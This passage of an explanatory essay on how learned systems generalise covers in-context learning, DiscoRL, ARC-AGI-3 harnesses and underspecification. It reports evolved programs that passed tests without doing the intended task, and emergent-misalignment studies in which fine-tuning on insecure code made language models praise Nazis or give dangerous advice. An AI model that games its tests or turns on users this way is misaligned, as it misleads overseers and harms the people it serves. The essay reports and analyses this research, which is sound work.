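The span of the training tasks explains some failures. Goddard and colleagues report that in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025), transformers failed on tasks at right angles to their training tasks. Such tasks lie as far outside the span as possible. But the span does not explain the switch at 120°, because the tasks in even a 15° cap span all ten dimensions. Kwon and colleagues consider the cap experiments intractable to analyse, and Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the switch to future work.

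*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) gives a condition on task diversity for a similar one-layer model that solves several equations at once. The model generalises to shifted tasks if and only if the training tasks meet this condition. The paper leaves open whether the cases people care about meet it.

### Tasks that are rare in training

Real training data are more likely to contain many tasks of some kinds and very few of others than to have a sharp edge like a cap's. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for a linear-attention model's error when the mix of tasks differs between training and testing.

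Letey and colleagues begin with a simple measure of mismatch, which divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction and sums the results. Suppose the training variances are 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the test tasks vary in only one of these directions, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is about 1.1 for the first direction and 10 for the second. Their own measure also accounts for noise and limited numbers of tasks and examples.

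Their measure, derived for linear attention, also ranked the errors of a two-layer transformer with non-linear steps almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simple ratio had a rank correlation of 0.96. This is good support for the coverage view, which needs a measure of distance that researchers choose before seeing the results. But the test covered only linear tasks, for which such a measure is easy to define.

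Letey and colleagues also found that drawing more tasks from the training distribution can increase the error if the test tasks lie in a direction that is weak in that distribution. This is probably because the model learns more accurately from a larger sample that this direction seldom matters. Concentrating the training on fewer directions than the test would use also helped in some cases with few training tasks.

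Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask how much weight a training distribution should give to extreme tasks. They prove an upper bound on the error of an ideal Bayesian learner after T examples. The part of the bound that depends on the training distribution is proportional to log(1/p)/T, where p is the true task's probability density under that distribution. If log(1/p) doubles, the same bound requires about twice as many examples.

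The table compares two training distributions for tasks with one coefficient. Both have the same mean and variance, but one is normal and the other is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives extreme values much more weight. The entries are log(1/p), using natural logarithms.

| Distance of the new task from the average | Normal distribution | Heavy-tailed distribution |
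|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 standard deviations | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 standard deviations | 50.9 | 9.7 |

For a task ten standard deviations out, a learner trained on the normal distribution needs about five times as many examples as one trained on the heavy-tailed distribution, though at two standard deviations it needs slightly fewer. If a task has zero density in training, such as one outside a cap, even the ideal learner's error may not fall to zero, however many examples it sees. A heavy-tailed distribution avoids this because it has no edge. Distant tasks are still inside the training distribution, so a learner trained on it can handle them.

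Heavier tails bring this robustness, but a model may then need more training tasks before it does as well on new tasks as on its training tasks. Extreme tasks are an important part of a heavy-tailed distribution, and a small sample may contain hardly any of them. Azizian and Hasan's other main theorem accordingly gives a weaker guarantee for heavier tails.

Their experiments with transformers on linear regression showed the same trade-off. With unlimited training tasks, heavy tails lowered errors on distant test tasks and raised them on nearby ones. With few training tasks, the advantage on distant tasks disappeared. People who want a robust model therefore have a reason to include unusual tasks, but only if they can collect enough tasks in total.

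The robustness theorem assumes that training produces the ideal Bayesian learner. Raventós and colleagues and Goddard and colleagues both found transformers that generalised because they were not ideal Bayesian learners. Azizian and Hasan acknowledge the assumption but point out that their transformers still followed the predicted trends. Their result is best read as describing what the training distribution can guarantee, and a model's other biases may add to that.

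### What carries over to large models

The particular numbers, such as the half-angle of 120°, will not carry over to translation or programming, because no natural angle separates one such task from another. Goddard and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure similarity between tasks in more general settings. Without such a measure, nobody can calculate what share of the possible tasks a language model's training covered, or whether a new request lies in the span of the tasks it was trained on.

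Some of the qualitative findings are more likely to hold. The difference between many tasks and varied tasks does not depend on linearity, and neither does the possibility that a model generalises by departing from the best fit to its training distribution. Azizian and Hasan think their conclusions apply directly to models that make predictions from tables. For text, they suggest more cautiously that including many rare kinds of task in the training data may make in-context learning more robust but require more data.

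In one experiment, they trained transformers on sequences in which earlier values influence later ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this influence was strong and long-lasting, but made almost no difference when it was weak. Words often depend on others far back in the text, so a language model may need more tasks than the regression experiments suggest.

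The evidence is weakest on new kinds of task. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that regression studies have tested new tasks only within their own framework. But a language model's users may explain a task in words, or ask for something that combines several kinds of work. Success across a whole sphere of linear tasks is little evidence that a model can handle such requests, and Wang and colleagues' results give reason to expect worse performance when the kind of task changes. However, a language model trains on a far greater range of functions than their models did, so more tasks will be of a kind it was trained on.

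Yan and colleagues looked for their two methods in 12 existing language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They gave the models examples of ordinary word tasks, such as translating into French or finding opposites, and of the same tasks with an unnatural change to the words or answers. As a model was given more examples of an ordinary task, its internal activity approached a pattern characteristic of that task. On the altered tasks, the activity stayed almost at right angles to the ordinary tasks' patterns, as it had for new tasks in the small transformers. One of the 12 models was a partial exception.

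This resemblance is suggestive, but Yan and colleagues only observed the language models' activity. They did not remove parts of it, as they had with the dice, to test whether the models used a separate method for the altered tasks. Their analysis also failed for a small transformer trained on sequences with nested brackets, where predicting the next bracket depends on the whole history rather than a short summary of it. They leave open which kinds of natural data allow such a summary.

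## How much of the generality comes from the designers

When a transformer trained on part of a sphere of tasks succeeds on the rest, some of the credit belongs to the people who set up the experiment. They decided that every task would be linear, how many examples each prompt would contain, and that training would minimise squared error. Decisions like these put people's knowledge into a learning system in at least seven places:

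- the architecture, as when ReLU units make a network continue in straight lines outside its data
- the training data, as when a robotics team decides which kitchens to film in
- the objective, as when a penalty for instability leads a learner to prefer the heater to the thermometer
- the search space, as when the physicist's algorithm looks only among polynomials
- the stopping rule, which matters because a model's error on new tasks can start to rise partway through training
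- the test, as when Bloom picks Erdős problems that someone can state in Lean
- the harness, which is the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions

Nobody can avoid all of these decisions. The dispute is about how much of a system's success on new problems they account for.

### Building in less

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers should give their programs methods for discovering things and as little as possible of what people have already discovered. He based this on the history of AI. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept writing their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search or learning, and so could make use of faster computers, eventually overtook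 theirs.

This advice still allows designers to build in some assumptions. Sutton approves of modern vision networks, which use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can then detect it in the others. Convolution is an assumption about pictures, but a much more general one than a hand-written description of an ear.

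In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, apply the same thinking to training data. They expect human writing to run short as a source of improvement and want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. One example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. People supplied the checker but very little of the data. Silver and Sutton also expect users to influence how an agent's success is measured. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Someone still has to decide that these measurements represent fitness, so part of the designers' contribution moves from the data to the objective.

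Gary Marcus made a similar point about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. In his 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, he disputed the idea that such programs start from nothing. AlphaZero's designers had built in the rules, a network laid out to suit the structure of a board, and tree search, a procedure that examines possible moves, the replies to them, and so on.

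Marcus is right that AlphaZero did not start from nothing. It had the rules, board structure and search before training, but it played badly then, so those alone do not explain its strength. It may not be possible to divide the credit between what was built in and what was learned. Suppose a program wins 10% of its games with search alone, 20% with learning alone, 90% with both and none with neither. Search adds 10 points on its own and 70 points when added to learning, and neither figure is its share of the 90%.

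We can still ask whether a system does as well when people supply less. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, kept the hand-designed tree search but learned to predict the results of its moves, so the search no longer needed the rules. It played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero.

### Deutsch's walking robot

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch raises the same doubt about artificial evolution. He imagines a graduate student who wants a robot to walk. She designs its legs, motors and sensors, then writes subroutines, such as one that makes it veer by any given angle. Together the subroutines form a language for describing ways of walking. She writes a simple program in this language. A computer makes random variations of it, tests each one in a simulation, keeps the one that walks best and varies that one. After thousands of rounds, the robot walks well.

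Deutsch agrees that this is a useful technique and that it involves variation and selection. He doubts that it creates knowledge, because the student's creativity is a more obvious explanation of the result. Her subroutines contain general truths about geometry and mechanics, and she had walking in mind when she wrote them. He adds that such programs always seem to stop improving once they reach the intended aim, which is what we would expect if the knowledge came from the student, although he acknowledges that biological evolution often gets stuck too.

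Some invented numbers show how much a language can contribute. Suppose the student's language has 20 commands and a walking program uses ten of them. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, programs of that length, so picking one takes about 43 bits. If each command stands for 100 bytes of machine code, picking the same program from all strings of machine code of the same length takes 8,000 bits. On this count, evolution supplied at most 43 of the 8,000 bits. The count exaggerates the student's share, because a great many strings of machine code would make the robot walk equally well. But the language still greatly narrows the search before evolution starts, just as the choice of programming language affects which rules count as simple.

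Deutsch proposes an experiment without the student. He would start with a robot that already has some practical job and happens to be able to walk, replace its program with random numbers, and use the kind of errors its processor makes anyway as mutations. He would then simulate any number of rounds of variation and selection. Deutsch writes that he is mistaken if the robot ever walks better than it did originally, and "very much mistaken" if it goes on improving after that.

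Success in this experiment would be strong evidence against Deutsch, but failure would only weakly support him. Nearly all random programs do nothing useful, so selection might have no better walkers to keep at the start. A process that cannot start from random machine code could still create some knowledge when it starts from a helpful language. Deutsch says that the language would have to evolve along with the walking for his experiment to work, and that nobody knows how this happened in the early history of life.

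Researchers who work with artificial evolution often have the opposite impression. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) contains 32 stories, chosen from researchers' submissions, about evolved programs that surprised their makers. Some programs passed a test without doing what the researchers wanted, and others exploited unknown bugs. Lehman and colleagues conclude that good digital models of evolution "do not blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators".

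The bugs are the best evidence for this, because a programmer cannot deliberately supply knowledge of a bug she has never noticed. But that knowledge is useful only inside one faulty simulator, and Deutsch is interested in knowledge that applies widely. The other surprises are harder to interpret, because a student may be astonished by a way of walking that follows from her own subroutines. Deutsch says that even the programmer cannot judge how much she contributed. The stories also came from a call for surprising results, so they cannot show how often such results occur.

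### A learning rule that starts at random

DiscoRL, which worked out its own learning rule, meets part of Deutsch's challenge because the rule starts as random numbers. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper that Silver co-wrote, describes the system. Researchers ordinarily write the rule that turns a reinforcement learning agent's rewards into changes to its weights, but in DiscoRL a second network, the meta-network, provides it.

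The system runs one optimisation inside another. In the inner one, each agent plays a game using a network that outputs a probability for each action and some extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network, which all the agents share, takes these outputs and the agent's rewards and computes a loss, a number that the agent then reduces by adjusting its own weights. The outer optimisation measures how well the agents play after these adjustments. It works out how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' rewards, and changes those weights to increase the rewards.

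If θ stands for an agent's weights and η for the meta-network's, a single round looks like this:

θ′ = θ − a × (slope of the loss L with respect to θ)

η′ = η + b × (slope of the reward J(θ′) with respect to η)

The constants a and b set the size of the steps. The loss L depends on η, so changing η changes the agent's final weights and therefore its reward.

An agent with a single weight w shows how the outer optimisation can repair a bad rule. Suppose the agent's score is −(w − 3)², so the best weight is 3. The game also produces a signal s, which is 1 when w is too low and −1 when it is too high. The learning rule adds η × s to the weight. If η starts at −0.5, the rule moves the weight away from 3. An agent that starts at w = 1 moves to 0.5, and its score falls from −4 to −6.25. The slope of the new score with respect to η is 5, so the outer optimisation raises η. Once η reaches 0.5, the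 same agent moves from 1 to 1.5 and its score improves to −2.25. The rule now also helps an agent that starts at w = 5, because a positive η moves the weight towards 3 from either side.

Oh and colleagues first trained the meta-network on 57 Atari video games, then used the finished rule to train new agents on those games. The agents' average score was 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This was higher than any earlier learning rule had achieved on these games. The average covers only the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate it.

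That result comes from the games that shaped the rule. ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, provides better evidence of generalisation because the meta-network had not trained on it. The rule did well there too, though the new agents still had to learn to play each game.

The choice of environments made a large difference. When the researchers added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the 57 Atari games, bringing the total to 103 environments, the resulting rule did better on other games outside its training set. A rule learned from 57 simple grid-worlds did much worse than the one learned from the 57 Atari games, so a large number of environments is not enough. However, neither comparison isolates the effect of variety. The grid-worlds were simpler than the Atari games as well as more alike, and the move from 57 to 103 environments increased their number,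 variety and difficulty together.

People also fixed several features of the rule in advance:

- Each agent had to make one set of predictions about its situation and another about each action it could take there.
- The rule could use bootstrapping, which means training an earlier prediction to agree with a later one. A forecaster does this if she corrects Monday's forecast for Saturday using Friday's, without waiting for Saturday.
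- The meta-network applied the same weights to every action.
- Agents also learned a value function, a prediction of future reward that people had defined. Performance dropped when the researchers removed it.

Oh and colleagues emphasise that the rule works in environments with "radically different observations and action spaces", and some of these design decisions help to explain why. The meta-network receives the agent's predictions and rewards rather than the picture on the screen, so different pictures affect it only indirectly. It also uses the same weights for every action, so it can handle a game with more of them. These decisions made it possible to run the rule in a very different game, but it took training to make the rule good.

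The training did contribute something that the designers had not. It produced a better learning rule than those researchers had spent decades writing by hand. Some of the unassigned predictions also came to carry useful information, for example about large upcoming rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be. The rule's performance seems better evidence of new knowledge than a researcher's surprise, because other people can measure it on games that were not used in training. Deutsch could still answer that the value function and the form of the predictions are a language that reinforcement learning experts designed for the purpose. To meet his challenge in full, the system would have to start without either.

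### Problems the developers have not seen

Another approach leaves the designers' contribution in place and tests for Chollet's developer-aware generalisation, using problems new to both the system and its developers.

The history of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles shows why the developers matter. In the original version, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the program that won the first competition in 2020. The program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. These puzzles were new to it, but its developers had chosen the operations with this sort of puzzle in mind, so much of its ability to handle new ones came from the developers.

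Developers can also add knowledge through training data. If a computer can generate similar puzzles and check the answers, a company can train a model on millions of them, until nearly every hidden puzzle resembles one it has practised on. The foundation believes this has happened with recent models, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it reports that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it does not show how much of the model's score depended on those data.

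ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the aim, and has to discover all three by acting. The score for each completed level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

The human figure comes from members of the public playing the game for the first time. A system that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. The formula rewards efficient learning, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, so a system gains little from trying actions at random until something works.

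The foundation deliberately made the 110 private games unlike the 25 public ones. It also checked that the games differed by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. If two games each have a 1,000-line solution, but a single 900-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

The foundation's own choices affect what the test measures. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols, but they rely on ideas such as persistent objects, symmetry, gravity and characters with goals. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them could finish. So although the rules are new to a human player, the games suit the assumptions people already have. A system that fails might be bad at learning in general, or it might lack those assumptions.

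### Harnesses made for the test

The foundation wants to exclude two kinds of preparation. Developers might prepare a system for particular games. As an extreme example, the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Developers might also prepare a system for this type of game, by training it on many imitations or putting useful strategies into its harness. Such a system could do well on the private games without being able to learn anything outside the benchmark.

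When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its official test used no special harness. The foundation told each model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to submit an action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%.

The same model could do far better with a harness. One built by a team at Duke University let a model write and run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. The foundation had researchers develop such harnesses on three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the Duke harness.

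The foundation concludes from these results that the model could perceive the grid and submit moves, since it succeeded at TR87 with help. It also concludes that gains from a harness do not carry over from games its makers have seen to games they have not. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second, because TR87 is not among the three games that the foundation names as the harnesses' targets. On that account, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. This is still poor evidence of general ability, but a harness that worked only on games its makers had seen would have failed on both.

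Harnesses remain popular in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. According to ARC Prize (2026), the first milestone prize went to a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness. The harness converts the state of the game into Python variables, so it was people who decided that the model should treat each game as a programming problem.

A system can also do part of this work itself. *Continual Harness* describes an agent that edits its own skills, memory and helper programs while it plays. Karten and his colleagues still made three changes by hand for ARC-AGI-3, to improve the agent's exploration and use of tools. One change affected when the system rebuilds the model's prompt. Such changes are small compared with writing a strategy for a game, but Karten and his colleagues made them knowing which test the agent would take.

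### Whether memory counts as help

Some parts of a harness contain no strategy. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation into the poor results of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 7.8%. They found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts.

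Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output was about a sixth as long. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The 13.3% is the right figure to compare with 38.3%, since the 7.8% comes from a separate test. It is also unclear how a system that scores 38.3% on the public games would score on the private ones. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set, the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

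By September, the foundation was testing models with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own system for preserving reasoning and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for OpenAI's next flagship model on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort.

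| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Changing only the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. Extra effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other. One likely reason is that a model with only its notes has to work out part of the game again at each move, and more reasoning helps it do so.

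The harness accounts for only part of Astra's improvement over Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

OpenAI defends the higher scores by arguing that people use its models with these settings, and that it trained the models to work this way. Any developer can turn the settings on, and they contain no information about the games. Human testers also remember why they made their last move. Erasing a model's reasoning is a design decision too, and it can hide an ability the model has. Chollet seems to accept much of this. Noqta, a technology blog, quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing "general-purpose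 API settings available to all API users".

The argument for the Standard harness is that it tests the model separately from the product around it. Each company manages memory in its own way, so a score from the Provider Adapter harness partly measures that company's engineering. Outsiders also cannot read the preserved reasoning, which ARC Prize describes as opaque. With the Standard harness, every model works under the same conditions and must select what to write down, which is arguably part of learning a new game. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things.

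OpenAI has the better argument about whether people supplied the solutions. Two on/off settings give four combinations, so choosing the best one after seeing the scores conveys at most two bits of information about the games, which is far too little to describe how to win even one of them. A hand-written harness can contain thousands of bits of strategy. Memory clearly makes a large difference to what Astra can do, but it does so by letting the model use what it has already found out about the game.

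Training is a more serious concern, because harness comparisons cannot show what a model was trained on. The public games had been available for more than five months when Astra came out, and by July OpenAI staff were studying Sol's attempts at them. Astra's developers therefore knew the test's format, although the private games were meant to be kept from them. If Astra's training included many similar games, its score would be weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation, even if it included none of the private ones. A new type of test, announced only after the model was finished, would give better evidence.

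Astra's way of playing suggests more than recall. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The shorthand bears on Deutsch's claim that a language has to evolve along with the knowledge it expresses. But Astra's training gave it human languages and notations to build on, so it started with far more than random numbers. Marcus's requirement that a mind apply rules to variables also seems a weaker argument for building such rules in by hand if a trained network can write them for itself.

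The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The foundation's games are deterministic and have fixed aims, so they cannot show how a system would cope with an open-ended problem. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The designers' contribution may also become harder to see. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which outside researchers first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. On a test that allows no harness, such an idea would then count as part of the model's own ability, even though people had put it there.

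## Whether behaviour outside the data can be specified and tested

Developers need to state what they want from a system and check that they got it. They can write down the required behaviour of ordinary software, but the specification of a learned system usually consists of the training data, the objective and the test set, and developers accept any rule that scores well on them. If the physicist's slightly noisy readings all lie between 0 and 1, the parabola and the first cubic both score well, so her specification does not require a prediction of 9 at setting 3.

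### Fifty networks with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how often this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

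The spread is more informative than the low average. If the training data had simply favoured a misleading clue, networks trained the same way should all have failed to about the same extent. Instead, an arbitrarily chosen number affected how well each network coped.

D'Amour and colleagues also give a simpler example, a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers, β and D. β is the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit the counts. About 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. Another week of early counts would hardly help to distinguish the two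 cases, but observing how long patients stay infectious would.

Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers tested a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million other images. Its standard deviation was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 on low-contrast images, where ResNet-50's was 0.8. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

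Even complete agreement between models does not show that a specification is complete. In the collage experiment by Teney and colleagues, all the standard networks relied on the same handwritten digit, although three other images predicted the label equally well. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that write code from incomplete descriptions. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the incompletely described tasks in a collection called MBPP, all ten programs from a model behaved the same way.

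### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour much more broadly than anyone intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained unrequested and undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

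*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a flaw implies bad intentions only when the user did not ask for it.

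The second control is good evidence that the answers in a dataset do not alone determine what a model learns from them. The original data fit both the rule "put security flaws in Python code" and the rule "harm the user when you can". Testing the model on more coding requests would not distinguish the two. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument that the broad rule is more stable and fits the training data better than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a narrower rule by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved better outside it.

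Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance, while good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made answers less aligned in all four large model families tested. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each, only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Most of the affected models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. The effect therefore seems real, but it depends on the model and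 the length of training.

Stating a legitimate purpose in the training requests greatly reduced misalignment but did not always remove it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with legitimate requests on GPT-4.1, and the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they surrounded the questions with a note about preparing class materials, which resembled the training requests, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and for GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which this control was also more misaligned than the original model.

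Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the pattern is predictable. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each one was from the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is inflated because it uses the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as advice instead of code, while keeping their content the same roughly halved the effect.

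These results support the coverage view, since the distances came from the model before its fine-tuning. A developer could also use the distances to choose which prompts to test first. But the researchers already knew they were looking for harmful answers, while a developer who faces a new side effect may not know what to look for.

### Tests far from the training data

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it can catch a learner that does well only on its training examples. For a general task, developers also need to catch a learner that does well on new data from that source but fails on other parts of the task. One proposal is to make the test set as different as possible from the training data while keeping it within the task.

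Suppose developers want a system that can explain what a computer program will do. They could train it on Python and C++, adjust its settings using Lisp as well, and save Java for the final test. Success on Java would be much better evidence of the general ability than success on more Python. If they wanted a system only for Python, Java would be outside the task, and they should test unusual Python programs instead. The developers have to decide what the task includes, because the training data fit both descriptions.

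They also have to know which differences matter. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives this answer, and so does moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

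All 50 training runs scored 100% on an ordinary test. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, every run that settled into stable behaviour scored either 0% or 100%. This second test worked because linguists already knew both rules. Sentences with new animals and longer endings would also have differed from the training data, but both rules could have handled them perfectly.

Developers face a similar problem after they release a model, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose the average recorded age of a company's customers falls. Younger people may have joined, or faulty software may be entering zero for missing ages. The company can test how the change affects its model by reproducing the change in older data with known answers, but only if it knows which of the two happened.

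Testing a model on questions as unlike its training data as possible can miss harmful behaviour. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions the criticism that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when they told it to write its answers as Python strings, which made the questions more like the training data. Tests far from the training data are good at exposing a rule that is too narrow, but finding a harmful rule that only certain cues trigger may take unusual requests that resemble the training data.

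Developers with two candidate models can look for inputs on which the models disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that decides between two candidates. A reading at setting 2 would be enough to tell the physicist's two curves apart. The search only works if the models differ in the way that matters, so it would not reveal a shortcut that both had learned.

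### How selection uses up a test

A test becomes less informative as people use it to choose between systems. If a test has n independently drawn items, the chance that a system's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), by the same inequality that gives the Occam bound. For the highest-scoring of k systems, this limit is multiplied by k. On average, the highest score exceeds that system's true accuracy by at most √(ln k / (2n)), which grows with k.

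For 1,000 systems and 100 items, the limit is √(ln 1000 / 200), or about 0.19. A winner that scores 80% could easily have a true accuracy in the 60s. If all 1,000 systems guess the answers to yes/no questions, the best will typically score about 66%. With 10,000 items, the limit falls to about 0.02.

This calculation assumes that nobody uses the scores to build another system. Suppose a developer takes all the guessing systems that scored above 50% and has them vote on each answer. The vote will be right on about 97% of the 100 test items, because she selected systems whose guesses happened to match the answers to those items. On new items it will be right half the time.

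A very distinct test has the same weakness. If developers keep adjusting their system until it does well on Java, they have added Java to its specification and need another language for the next test. They should therefore keep several tests in reserve and use each one rarely. This is also a reason to keep most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private.

Random seeds add to the uncertainty when researchers compare methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that, in 86% of papers on classifying medical images, the claim that one method outperformed another had more than a 5% chance of being false. That estimate leaves out differences between seeds, and researchers need more evidence when they include them.

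### What people can specify instead

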